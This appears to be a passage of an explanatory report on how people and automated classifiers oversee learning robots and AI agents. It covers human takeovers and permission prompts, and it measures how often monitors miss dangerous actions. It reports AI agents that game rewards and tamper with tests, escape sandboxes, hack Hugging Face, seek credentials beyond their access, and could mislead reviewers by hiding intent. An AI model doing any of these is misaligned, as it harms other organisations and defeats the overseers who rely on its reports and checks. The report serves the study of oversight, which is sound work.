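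The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, and for a while follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis the agent still considers possible. If so, the action must be safe, because the advisor never enters traps. Otherwise, the agent delegates to the advisor.

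In the lava grid, for example, suppose that one of the agent's ten hypotheses places the lava to the right of cell 33 and the other nine place it elsewhere. Under that one hypothesis, the advisor would never move right from cell 33, so the agent delegates. If the advisor then moves right, the agent rules out the hypothesis and can make that move by itself from then on.

Kosoy's agent can become better than its advisor, while the agents of Plaut and colleagues are only guaranteed to do nearly as well as their mentor. For Kosoy's agent, an advisor who picks at random among safe actions would be enough, because the agent learns from the advisor which actions are safe and works out for itself which are best.

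The number of delegations also grows slowly, in proportion to (1 − γ)^(−1/4), where γ is the discount factor. An agent that plans 10,000 times further ahead therefore makes only 10 times as many delegations. But the constants are large. Suppose there are ten hypotheses and four actions, and the advisor chooses the best action slightly more than 10% of the time. Even with favourable values for the remaining constants, the agent has to plan about 3 × 10¹⁵ steps ahead before the bound on its average loss falls below 1%.

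### What the theorems expect of a person

All three papers assume a helper who always answers in time and never gets tired. Kosoy's advisor must also never be wrong about traps. If a real advisor once takes a dangerous action by mistake and nothing bad happens, the agent rules out every hypothesis under which the advisor would never take that action. All the remaining hypotheses allow it, so from then on the agent treats the action as safe and may repeat it without asking.

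Plaut and colleagues allow the mentor to be imperfect, but they then judge the agent's safety against the mentor's own record, which can be poor. A mentor with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe at each step has almost no chance of getting through a million steps without one, so an agent can match that record and still be dangerous. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to abandon an application if no such mentor exists.

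The agent also has to recognise unfamiliar situations perfectly. In the sequel's example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry about the same risk of cancer. But if the risk jumps at 3 mm, a measure based only on size would treat two very different cases as similar, and the agent would not ask for help. Reliably detecting unfamiliar situations, such as the slippery patch in the simulated driving test, is still an open problem.

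Both papers by Plaut and colleagues also assume that the agent observes everything relevant. If a human driver pulls over because of a siren, an agent that has only a camera cannot detect the reason. It might copy the manoeuvre on a similar-looking road where there is no siren, or fail to ask for help the next time there is one.

### The person decides when to take over

Practical methods drop these guarantees and use approximate signals of danger. Many come from imitation learning, where a robot that copies recorded demonstrations can drift into situations the demonstrations don't cover. DAgger, an earlier method, addresses this by collecting the expert's actions in situations the robot gets into. In one version, a weighted coin toss at each step determines whether the robot carries out the expert's action or its own.

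In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue that human experts have difficulty when their steering works only on some steps, because they may feel a delay and overcorrect. With their method, the expert instead watches the robot and takes over on seeing it enter an unsafe region. The expert keeps uninterrupted control until the robot is safe, then hands control back. Such a *takeover* lasts for a stretch of time, unlike HIRL's blocking of single actions. The robot adds only the expert's actions during takeovers to its training data.

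Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road with parked cars about 30 metres apart. All the methods started from a policy trained on 10,000 recorded human actions, and collected up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or plain imitation, as measured by collisions and departures from the road. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the robot had more control, and by the fifth round the expert's action took effect on only about 44% of steps.

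These collision rates are evidence that policies trained on takeovers drive more safely afterwards, but they don't show that training was safe. In the tests with a real car, the obstacles were simulated, and a separate safety driver monitored the car at all times. HG-DAgger reduces how often the person has to steer, but they still have to watch throughout training. Kelly and colleagues note that the method is unsuitable where the expert cannot quickly recognise and respond to danger.

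It also moves towards a robot that could call for help itself. The policy consists of several neural networks, and their disagreement is used to measure its *doubt*. The method records the doubt at each takeover and sets a safety threshold at the average of the last quarter of these values. Kelly and colleagues used the threshold only to evaluate the finished policy, but suggest that a later system could use it to hand over control. An average would be too high a threshold for calling the human. If the last quarter consisted of four takeovers, at doubts of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, the threshold would be 0.4, and the robot would not have called in the first two cases.

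### The robot decides when to ask

In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) point out that a few people cannot continuously watch a large fleet of robots, so the robots have to request help themselves. A robot using this method calls a person when a state is unusually novel or unusually risky.

*Novelty* is the disagreement between several policies trained on different samples of the human demonstrations. It misses some cases where the robot needs help, because some familiar situations demand great precision. Hoque and colleagues give the example of a robot moving a spoon close to someone's mouth. The second measure, *risk*, is 1 minus the estimated chance that the robot will reach its goal, with later success counting for less.

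The user sets a budget, such as calls on 1% of steps. The method sets the novelty and risk thresholds so that only 1% of the robot's earlier states exceeded each one. Once called, the person keeps control until the robot would act much as they do and its risk is below the median. The condition for returning control is stricter than the one for calling, which prevents control from passing rapidly back and forth.

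Fewer, longer takeovers can be less work. Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the person as

B = C × (L + I)

where C is the number of takeovers, L is the time lost in switching and I is the number of actions the person takes in each one. If switching costs 20 steps, ten takeovers of 5 actions each add up to a burden of 250. Four takeovers of 15 actions each come to only 140, although the person steers for longer in total.

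In one study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while doing a concentration task. Compared with the next best method, ThriftyDAgger improved the participants' performance on their own task by 58% and the robots' performance by 80%, and reduced the burden on the participants. When robots could still request help after training, they succeeded every time at inserting a peg in simulation and at routing a cable with a physical arm.

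The budget limits the person's workload and does not depend on how many states are dangerous. With a budget of 1%, the two thresholds together mark at most 2% of the earlier states. If 5% of those states were dangerous, at least three fifths of the dangerous ones would not have triggered a call, however well the robot ranked the states. An earlier takeover might still have covered some of them.

ThriftyDAgger defines risk as the chance of failing at the task. A robot that reliably delivers a cup but sometimes hits someone on the way is low-risk by this measure, unless hitting someone counts as failing the task. To protect against catastrophes, the method would need a separate estimate of the chance of causing one.

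### Asking after the mistake

In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) studied robots that get stuck. A robot arm that pushes an object off the table cannot pick it up again, so someone has to put it back before training can continue. Their method, PAINT, learns to recognise such irreversible states, avoid them, and request a reset after entering one.

The robot learns from a person who labels states as reversible or irreversible. The person needs to label only a few states, because every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible until someone resets the environment. The person can label the middle state of a recording first, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. For a recording of 100,000 steps, 17 labels are enough. A classifier trained on these labels estimates the probability that the current state is reversible, and the robot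 calls for help when this probability falls below 0.5.

PAINT also treats an irreversible state as if it gave a reward lower than any real one at every step forever. If the lowest real reward is 0, the penalty is 1 per step and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the value of entering such a state is −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100.

| Simulated task | Irreversible state | Labels | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Falling into a trench | 3,260 | Every 500 steps, on a schedule |
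| Moving a mug | Dropping it out of reach | 1,021 | 80 |
| Inserting a peg | Dropping it off the table | 2,083 | 124 |
| Running robot | Landing on its back | 8,748 | About 750 |

Earlier safety methods needed a label at every step, or 200,000 labels in the maze and 3 million for the running robot. In the mug and peg tasks, PAINT needed about one reset per 25,000 steps, which Xie and colleagues report was up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods. Another method used only 10 resets but made no meaningful progress, so a low number of calls is not a success in itself.

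The robot can enter an irreversible state at most once between resets, so the peg fell off the table at most about 124 times in roughly three million steps. That is a good result when the mistake is dropping a peg. But in PAINT the robot calls for help after the mistake, and the classifier has to be trained on examples of irreversible states, as Lipton and colleagues' fear model was. The method even benefits from letting the robot move at random for a while after the classifier predicts that it is stuck, because this supplies more varied examples, whereas in a real catastrophe people would want the robot to stop immediately.

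If PAINT's classifier fails to detect an irreversible state, the robot carries on while stuck. Xie and colleagues warn that this can considerably delay the next call for help if the robot first meets irreversible states late in training. But false alarms can be useful. In the maze, the classifier marked almost everything except the route to the goal as irreversible, including safe areas, which left the robot less to explore.

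### What a robot can learn from a takeover

A takeover shows that something was going wrong and how a person would correct it, and methods differ in which of these they use. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes several of these methods and bases its own system on one of them, HIL-SERL.

Suppose a robot is about to insert a USB plug crookedly. At step 40 the operator takes over, straightens the plug over the next 15 steps, and hands back control.

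| Method | What the robot learns from |
|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | The operator's 15 actions, which it copies |
| RLIF | A negative reward at step 40, when the takeover begins |
| HIL-SERL | The 15 corrective steps, stored both with the demonstrations and with the robot's other experience |

RLIF only requires the operator to know when to step in. The operator doesn't have to be good at the task, because RLIF doesn't assume that the corrections are close to the best possible actions. With a penalty of 1 for a takeover and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a step that leads to a takeover ten steps later loses 0.90 in value, so the robot learns to avoid the actions that lead up to a mistake as well as the mistake itself.

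But the robot then learns to avoid takeovers, which is not quite the same as avoiding danger. If the operator overlooks a dangerous movement that helps with the task, the robot may learn to repeat it, as the Road Runner agent learned to repeat dangerous actions that its blocker missed.

HIL-SERL, published in 2025, keeps the task reward and uses the corrections as examples of how to obtain it. Each training batch mixes the robot's own experience with demonstrations and corrections, so the robot continues to learn from the corrections after takeovers become rare. The robot can also outperform the operator, because it doesn't simply copy the operator's actions.

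The absence of a takeover can also be informative. Sirius, another method that Lin and colleagues describe, uses takeovers as evidence of how much the operator trusts the robot, and weights the recorded experience accordingly. MILE models why the person did or did not step in. Such inferences depend on the operator's attention, because the robot may mistake a lack of response for approval if the operator was looking away.

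### UniIntervene++

HIL-SERL still needs a skilled operator to watch the robot and decide when to take over and for how long. UniIntervene++ gives these decisions to a second learning agent, the *scheduler*. It repeatedly chooses one of three controllers and lets it act for a number of steps:

- The robot's own policy, which is still learning.
- *Trajectory correction*, which steers the arm back towards the path of a successful demonstration.
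- *CodePolicy*, a program that combines simple movements, such as opening the gripper, on the basis of where the objects appear to be.

The scheduler uses Q-learning to maximize the task reward minus a penalty for each use of the two assistants and for long stretches of control, so it learns to call them only when they improve the result. The robot's policy learns from all the experience collected, and the system stores the assistants' actions with the demonstrations, as HIL-SERL does with a person's corrections.

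If the assistants proved reliable, the scheduler might never let the robot try on its own. The system therefore regularly reserves a period in which the robot must act without assistance. The robot passes this test if it makes enough progress along the demonstrated path without straying too far from it. Repeated passes lengthen the next period, while straying too far or needing a safety stop shortens it.

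Lin and colleagues compared their system with HIL-SERL and two earlier automated methods on five tasks with a real robot arm, including USB insertion and towel folding. After training, they tested each method 60 times on each task.

| Method | Average success | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| AutoSERL | 73.67% | 14.29% |
| UniIntervene | 83.67% | 18.84% |
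| UniIntervene++ | 89.67% | 0.77% |

The reduction in human control is large. In the USB task, a person steered for roughly 17 seconds of about 29 minutes of training. The improvement in success is less certain. It corresponds to 269 successes out of 300 instead of 251, a difference of a little more than twice the standard error if the trials are independent. That standard error doesn't include how much results might vary if the researchers repeated the training.

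The two assistants took over most of the operator's work. Some form of assistance was in control for 56% of training steps, about the same share as the operator controlled under HIL-SERL. On a task that involved moving a ring, the robot's own policy was in control 36% of the time at first and 91% at the end, as its success rate without assistance rose from 0% to 88%.

Tests on two tasks indicate which parts of the system mattered most:

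| Version | Moving a ring | Folding a towel |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 0% | 0% |
| Without CodePolicy | 0% | 0% |
| Without trajectory correction | 50% | 47% |
| Controllers chosen with fixed probabilities | 75% | 80% |
| Full system | 88% | 85% |

Learning when to call for assistance raised success by 13 and 5 percentage points. A program that could help with the task made a much bigger difference. In writing CodePolicy, engineers did in advance what the operator would otherwise have done during training. This is possible only for tasks they can break down into simple steps.

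These results are evidence of faster learning with less manual control, but not of fewer catastrophes, which Lin and colleagues did not count. The scheduler's reward reflects danger only when it also makes the task fail. Lin and colleagues report that people took over mainly early in training, when the robot's policy could enter unsafe states. But the takeover rate depends on what the operator noticed, so the 0.00% rate in towel folding could mean that nothing dangerous happened or that nobody saw it.

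The scheduler also cannot call the person. Human takeover is a safety backstop outside the system, so someone has to notice the danger and step in without being asked. The 0.77% figure includes only the time people spent steering, not the time they had to spend watching. A person who needs to steer for 17 seconds in half an hour has much the same job as the operator in Tempe, although a robot arm folding towels can do far less harm than a car.

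MBHI, which checks predicted future steps before each action, could in principle supply the missing trigger by calling a person whenever it predicts a catastrophe. The periods without assistance would need the same protection, because they deliberately leave an unproven policy in control. That is acceptable when the worst outcome is as minor as a dropped ring.

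## Can people still block AI agents that act on real computer systems?

People can still block the actions of software agents, because a computer will usually wait for a person's answer before it deletes a file or sends a message. But users approve nearly every request, and large numbers of agents take too many actions for people to judge each one. By late 2026, automated classifiers were making many of these decisions. In the serious incidents of summer 2026, people intervened mainly after the fact, by pausing whole tests and training runs.

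### How an agent learns to use a computer

These agents are language models (neural networks that generate text) that can call *tools*, which are operations such as reading an email, transferring money or deleting a file. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the text the model works from, including the user's request, the model's earlier actions and their results. The action is whatever the model writes next, often a tool call.

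Developers train the model on practice tasks in isolated or simulated computer systems. In a typical task, the model has to repair a faulty program, and an automatic check returns a reward of 1 if the program then passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't. The model attempts the task many times, and training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely.

The reward covers only what the check measures. A model that deletes somebody's database while writing a working program still earns a reward of 1. So does a model that tampers with the tests, a form of *reward hacking*, which means earning the reward without doing the task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case from February 2026 in which a model in training began writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer. It also added many disclaimers to satisfy a reward for honesty. Anthropic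 went back to a copy of the model from before this behaviour, discarding three days of training, and changed the practice tasks. Restoring an earlier copy cannot undo anything a model has already done to other people's computers.

To find out where such habits lead, Anthropic trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its closed environment and attack other organisations' systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. People can therefore also intervene before training, by checking the tasks. When Anthropic did so in spring 2026, it flagged more than 10% of its environments for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks.

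### Which actions are catastrophic?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) grades the harm an agent can do on a scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a temporary file, which is easy to reverse, scores 0. Deleting rows from a company's live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

However, few commands are always unacceptable. Deleting a database is the right action if its owner has asked for it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user asking an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a program). The agent tries to delete branches on a shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In another example, an agent without the right access starts searching for other credentials it could use. The Pong blocker could recognise a catastrophic action from the screen and the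 proposed move, but an overseer of these agents also has to know what the user meant and who owns what.

Most of these catastrophes are locally avoidable, since stopping the last command prevents the damage. But that command can be hard to recognise. A break-in may consist of many steps that each look harmless, so an overseer who sees only the current step may not realise it is part of an attack.

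### Asking for permission

A *permission prompt* gives the user the role of HIRL's overseer. The software displays the proposed action and runs it only if the user allows it. It doesn't need to substitute another action, because the computer waits for the user's decision. After a denial, the agent looks for another way to proceed, much as the Road Runner agent had to choose again. But there is usually no lasting penalty, because the model's weights don't change while people are using it, so the agent may propose the same action in its next session.

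When Anthropic first described its automated alternative to permission prompts in Claude Code, its programming agent, it reported that users accepted 93% of the prompts. In its August 2026 announcement, it gave a figure of 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off, and 62% of users have at some point either used that mode or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, which control the computer directly. In June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that allows some commands without a prompt, and these rules were often broad enough to permit almost anything.

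As users gain experience with an AI agent, they give it more freedom and become less inclined to approve each step, according to The Decoder's report on an earlier Anthropic study. In that study, new users automatically approved everything in about 20% of sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often when something seems unusual, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, although The Decoder describes the difference as small.

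A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If only one proposed action in 100 is dangerous, a perfect overseer approves 99% of them. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, so they don't approve everything by reflex. To measure how well users block dangerous actions, researchers need to use actions they already know are dangerous.

### How many dangerous actions do people catch?

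Anthropic tested whether people block dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid professional testers who thought they were in an ordinary coding study. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run. The testers blocked 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

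Requiring approval from both the classifier and the testers would have raised the share of blocked commands only slightly, from 89.0% with the classifier alone to 89.6%. The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers blocked only 6 of those. If the two had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have blocked about 16.

These figures probably understate what a careful user can do, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make the classifier the default. In real use, among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% with the classifier. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, and a language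 model graded the harm.

People did much better in a smaller experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. The prompts described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions should have been blocked, so participants had less opportunity to become complacent.

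Most of the seven were minor, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. But when the assistant proposed permanently deleting an old work timesheet, 12 of the 34 participants in this group approved.

For a second group, a language model allowed routine actions and sent the rest to the participant for approval. It sent all seven unrequested actions, but participants approved them 46% of the time, so this kind of safeguard still depends on the person's decision.

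A third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. This group blocked the least, about 40%. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Only 16 rules were "never" rules, but these stopped all 31 unrequested actions they covered, whether or not anyone was paying attention. The comparison isn't fully randomised, because Yan assigned some later participants only to this group.

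### Classifiers with written rules

In August 2026, Anthropic made *auto mode* the default for Claude Code on most of its individual and team plans. In October, it announced the same change for most of its other apps. In this mode, a second language model reviews potentially harmful actions before they run. It follows more than twenty written rules, including rules against mass deletion and sending internal data outside the company. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve a dangerous action.

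OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, works inside a *sandbox*, a restricted part of the computer, and has to request approval for actions outside it. In *Auto-review* mode, another agent answers these requests instead of the user. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions at OpenAI:

- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval.
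- 713 went to the reviewer, which approved them.
- 7 went to the reviewer, which denied them. In 4 of these cases the agent found a safer way to continue, and in 3 it stopped and asked the user.

HIRL's blocker learned from an overseer's decisions, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI describe using general-purpose language models as classifiers that apply written policies. Such a classifier can recognise a catastrophe without first seeing 120 examples, and its developers can cover a new danger by adding a sentence to the policy. They use human decisions mainly to test the classifier.

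Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick answer and errs on the side of blocking. Alone, it would miss 6.6% of dangerous actions and block 8.5% of harmless ones. The second stage reconsiders every action the first flags, which reduces false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. HIRL's designers instead accepted more false alarms to avoid misses. The 17% figure comes from only 52 real actions, so the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

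In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness with tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the limits of the agent's authority were not. The classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions it reviewed. Over a third of all actions that changed something bypassed the classifier, because auto mode allows edits to the project's own files without review. Including these unreviewed actions, auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous ones.

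| Classifier | Test | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | Clearly dangerous commands from the study with paid testers | 11% | Not reported |
| Auto mode | Real actions beyond the user's request | 17% | 0.4% |
| Auto mode | Ambiguous tasks, reviewed actions only | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Auto-review | Artificial examples of actions beyond the user's request | 9.7% | 0.9% |

The false-alarm rates of 0.4% and 0.9% come from separate samples of ordinary use, and the second is accurate only if users were right to approve the actions in its sample. The miss rates differ so much because the tests contain different kinds of danger. None of them is the miss rate for a particular agent, which depends on how often that agent meets ambiguous cases.

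Neither company claims its classifier is a complete safeguard. Trębacz and colleagues found cases where Auto-review could be misled, and warn that it does not protect against a model that hides its intentions. Such a model might make a dangerous request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, which Auto-review does not check.

### Learning from users' decisions

The closest counterpart to HIRL's blocker is a model that predicts which personal data a user would let an agent share. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people to decide on hypothetical requests, such as whether a travel tool may see their passport number. Their model combines a language model, which is given the user's earlier decisions as examples, with a method that learns from people who made similar choices.

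The combined model predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. It granted 15.2% of the requests that users would have refused and refused 14.8% of those they would have granted. When it decided only high-confidence cases, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but about three quarters of the decisions were left to the user.

Users granted 69% of the requests in the data, so a program that approved every request would have been 69% accurate. The model was only 66.9% accurate without any record of a user's earlier decisions, and 77.7% accurate with one to four earlier queries. Wu and colleagues tested the model only on decisions that people had marked as "always" or "never". Yan's participants mostly avoided such firm answers, so predictions may be less accurate for decisions people prefer to make case by case.

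A more basic problem with training a blocker on permission prompts is that HIRL works only if the overseer's decisions are mostly right. If users approve 86% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, a blocker that copied them perfectly would do the same. Developers would need labels from people with the time and knowledge to examine each action, rather than from users who want to get on with their work.

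### Watching 30,000 agents

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at once on one of its internal platforms. If each agent acts every 10 seconds, together they take 3,000 actions per second. If a person needs 0.8 seconds for each decision, as in Pong, 2,400 people would have to be on duty at all times to review every action. Covering every hour of the week with 40-hour jobs would take about 10,000 employees.

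Judging a computer command takes longer than judging the position of a paddle. Yan's participants spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or about 7.9 seconds each. At that speed, reviewing 3,000 actions per second would require about 23,700 people, nearly one for every agent.

The number falls steeply if people judge only some of the actions. The table applies the proportions from OpenAI's example to these 30,000 agents, but agents at another company might behave differently.

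| What people judge | Decisions per second | People at 0.8 seconds each | People at 7.9 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 3,000 | 2,400 | 23,700 |
| Actions outside the sandbox | 216 | 173 | 1,700 |
| Cases in which the agent stops and asks | 0.9 | 1 | 7 |

Seven people are easy to find, but they would see only the actions that the automated classifier had already stopped. At 3,000 actions per second, the agents take about 259 million actions a day. If one in a million is dangerous and the classifier misses 17% of those, about 44 dangerous actions a day go ahead without a person reviewing them first.

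### What people did in the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two employees and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days to investigate. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary under the same title that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes were involved between 7 and 13 July. The agents were trying to fool the program that scored them on a test of hacking skill.

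Nobody blocked the attack as it unfolded. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company discovered on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made the attack public, that its own agents were probably responsible.

Anthropic reported on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cases, during security tests run by another organisation where internet access had been left open by mistake. According to Anthropic, the models had deliberately been run without their usual safeguards against hacking, so the incidents are weak evidence of how well those safeguards work. They do reveal a gap in oversight. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it had only used automated review of a sample of the records afterwards.

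In both companies, people responded by stopping much more than a single action:

- Anthropic paused security tests of unreleased models, and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.
- OpenAI withdrew a long-running model from internal use after it had taken unwanted actions, as OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes. It later restored limited access with monitoring of whole sequences of actions.
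- OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Its largest planned run remained on hold while it carried out smaller-scale training and evaluations.

A pause prevents further harm from the agents it covers, even if no one has worked out which of their actions are dangerous. But it also stops all their useful work, and it can't reverse what has already happened.

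When work resumed, more of the moment-to-moment oversight was automated. Anthropic added a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment. It blocks the action, ends the task and only then alerts a person. For training, Anthropic modified the classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. The first Road Runner blocker failed because it created such an incentive.

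eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI halts a process flagged by a security alert unless staff confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This protects against staff failing to respond. But if the process keeps running during those 30 minutes, an agent that acts every 10 seconds can take 180 more actions.

### Who has the final say?

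People arguably remain in charge, because they write the classifier's rules, decide when to pause a training run and can switch the agent off. Claude Code returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The opposing view is that machines already oversee individual actions. In OpenAI's example, the agent stopped for a person in 3 of 10,000 cases. People set the policy but no longer see most of the actions it governs, so they cannot notice a danger that the policy fails to mention. Human overseers were supposed to be valuable because they could notice such dangers.

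Both descriptions are accurate, but the second matters more for preventing catastrophes. The authority to stop a run helps only if someone learns of the danger in time, and in July OpenAI learned of it a week too late. Requiring human approval for every action again would not solve this, because people approve many dangerous commands.

Reserving human decisions for the few most dangerous actions seems more promising, but human review alone is not enough. Anthropic's testers approved more than four fifths of dangerous commands even early in a session, before fatigue could explain much. Some professional reviewers at Anthropic also dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, which left those environments in use for longer.

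Claude Code now makes some actions harder to approve. If the agent tries to send code or secrets to an outside destination, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally instead of clicking "allow". The extra effort may make people reconsider, although Anthropic gives no figures on how often they go ahead anyway.
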